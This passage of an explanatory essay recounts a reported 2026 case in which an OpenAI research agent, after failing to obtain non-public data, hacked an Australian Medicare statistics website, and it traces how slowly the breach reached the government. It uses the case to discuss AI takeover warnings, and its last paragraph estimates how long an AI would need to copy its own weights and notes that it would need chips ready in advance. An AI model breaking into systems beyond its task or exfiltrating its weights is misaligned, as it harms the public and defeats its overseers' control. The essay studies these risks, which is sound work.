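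Even a credible report from a large company can take a long time to be acted on. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent had no human accomplice and nobody informed on it, but the delays are unusually easy to follow because the Australian parliament has since published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case.

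According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. Early on 19 June, it then hacked into the Medicare site and took both public and non-public data. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

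OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and test runs. The company took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. It sent an email at 2.42 am on 10 September to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the site, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later during a routine check. After a weekend, they confirmed on 15 September that the site had the weakness OpenAI described. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

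The government knew nothing for 83 of the 88 days between the breach and the confirmation, until OpenAI sent its email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company admitted in October to botching its handling of the breach.

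A warning about an AI takeover might move faster. In its email, OpenAI described a software weakness and said there was no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, so the staff had no reason to alert a minister urgently. A frightened recruit could ring the police and insist on speaking to someone. But OpenAI was a well-known company with technical evidence, reporting its own mistake and offering to brief the agency, and a contractor with a strange story about a client would have none of those advantages.

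The AI might also use the delay to copy its own weights. Shulman gives the example of a model with 80 terabytes of weights. Copying that much data over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 18 hours, half the time that OpenAI's email sat unread. The copy would still need chips to run on, so an AI that expected somebody to report it would have to find enough of them beforehand.
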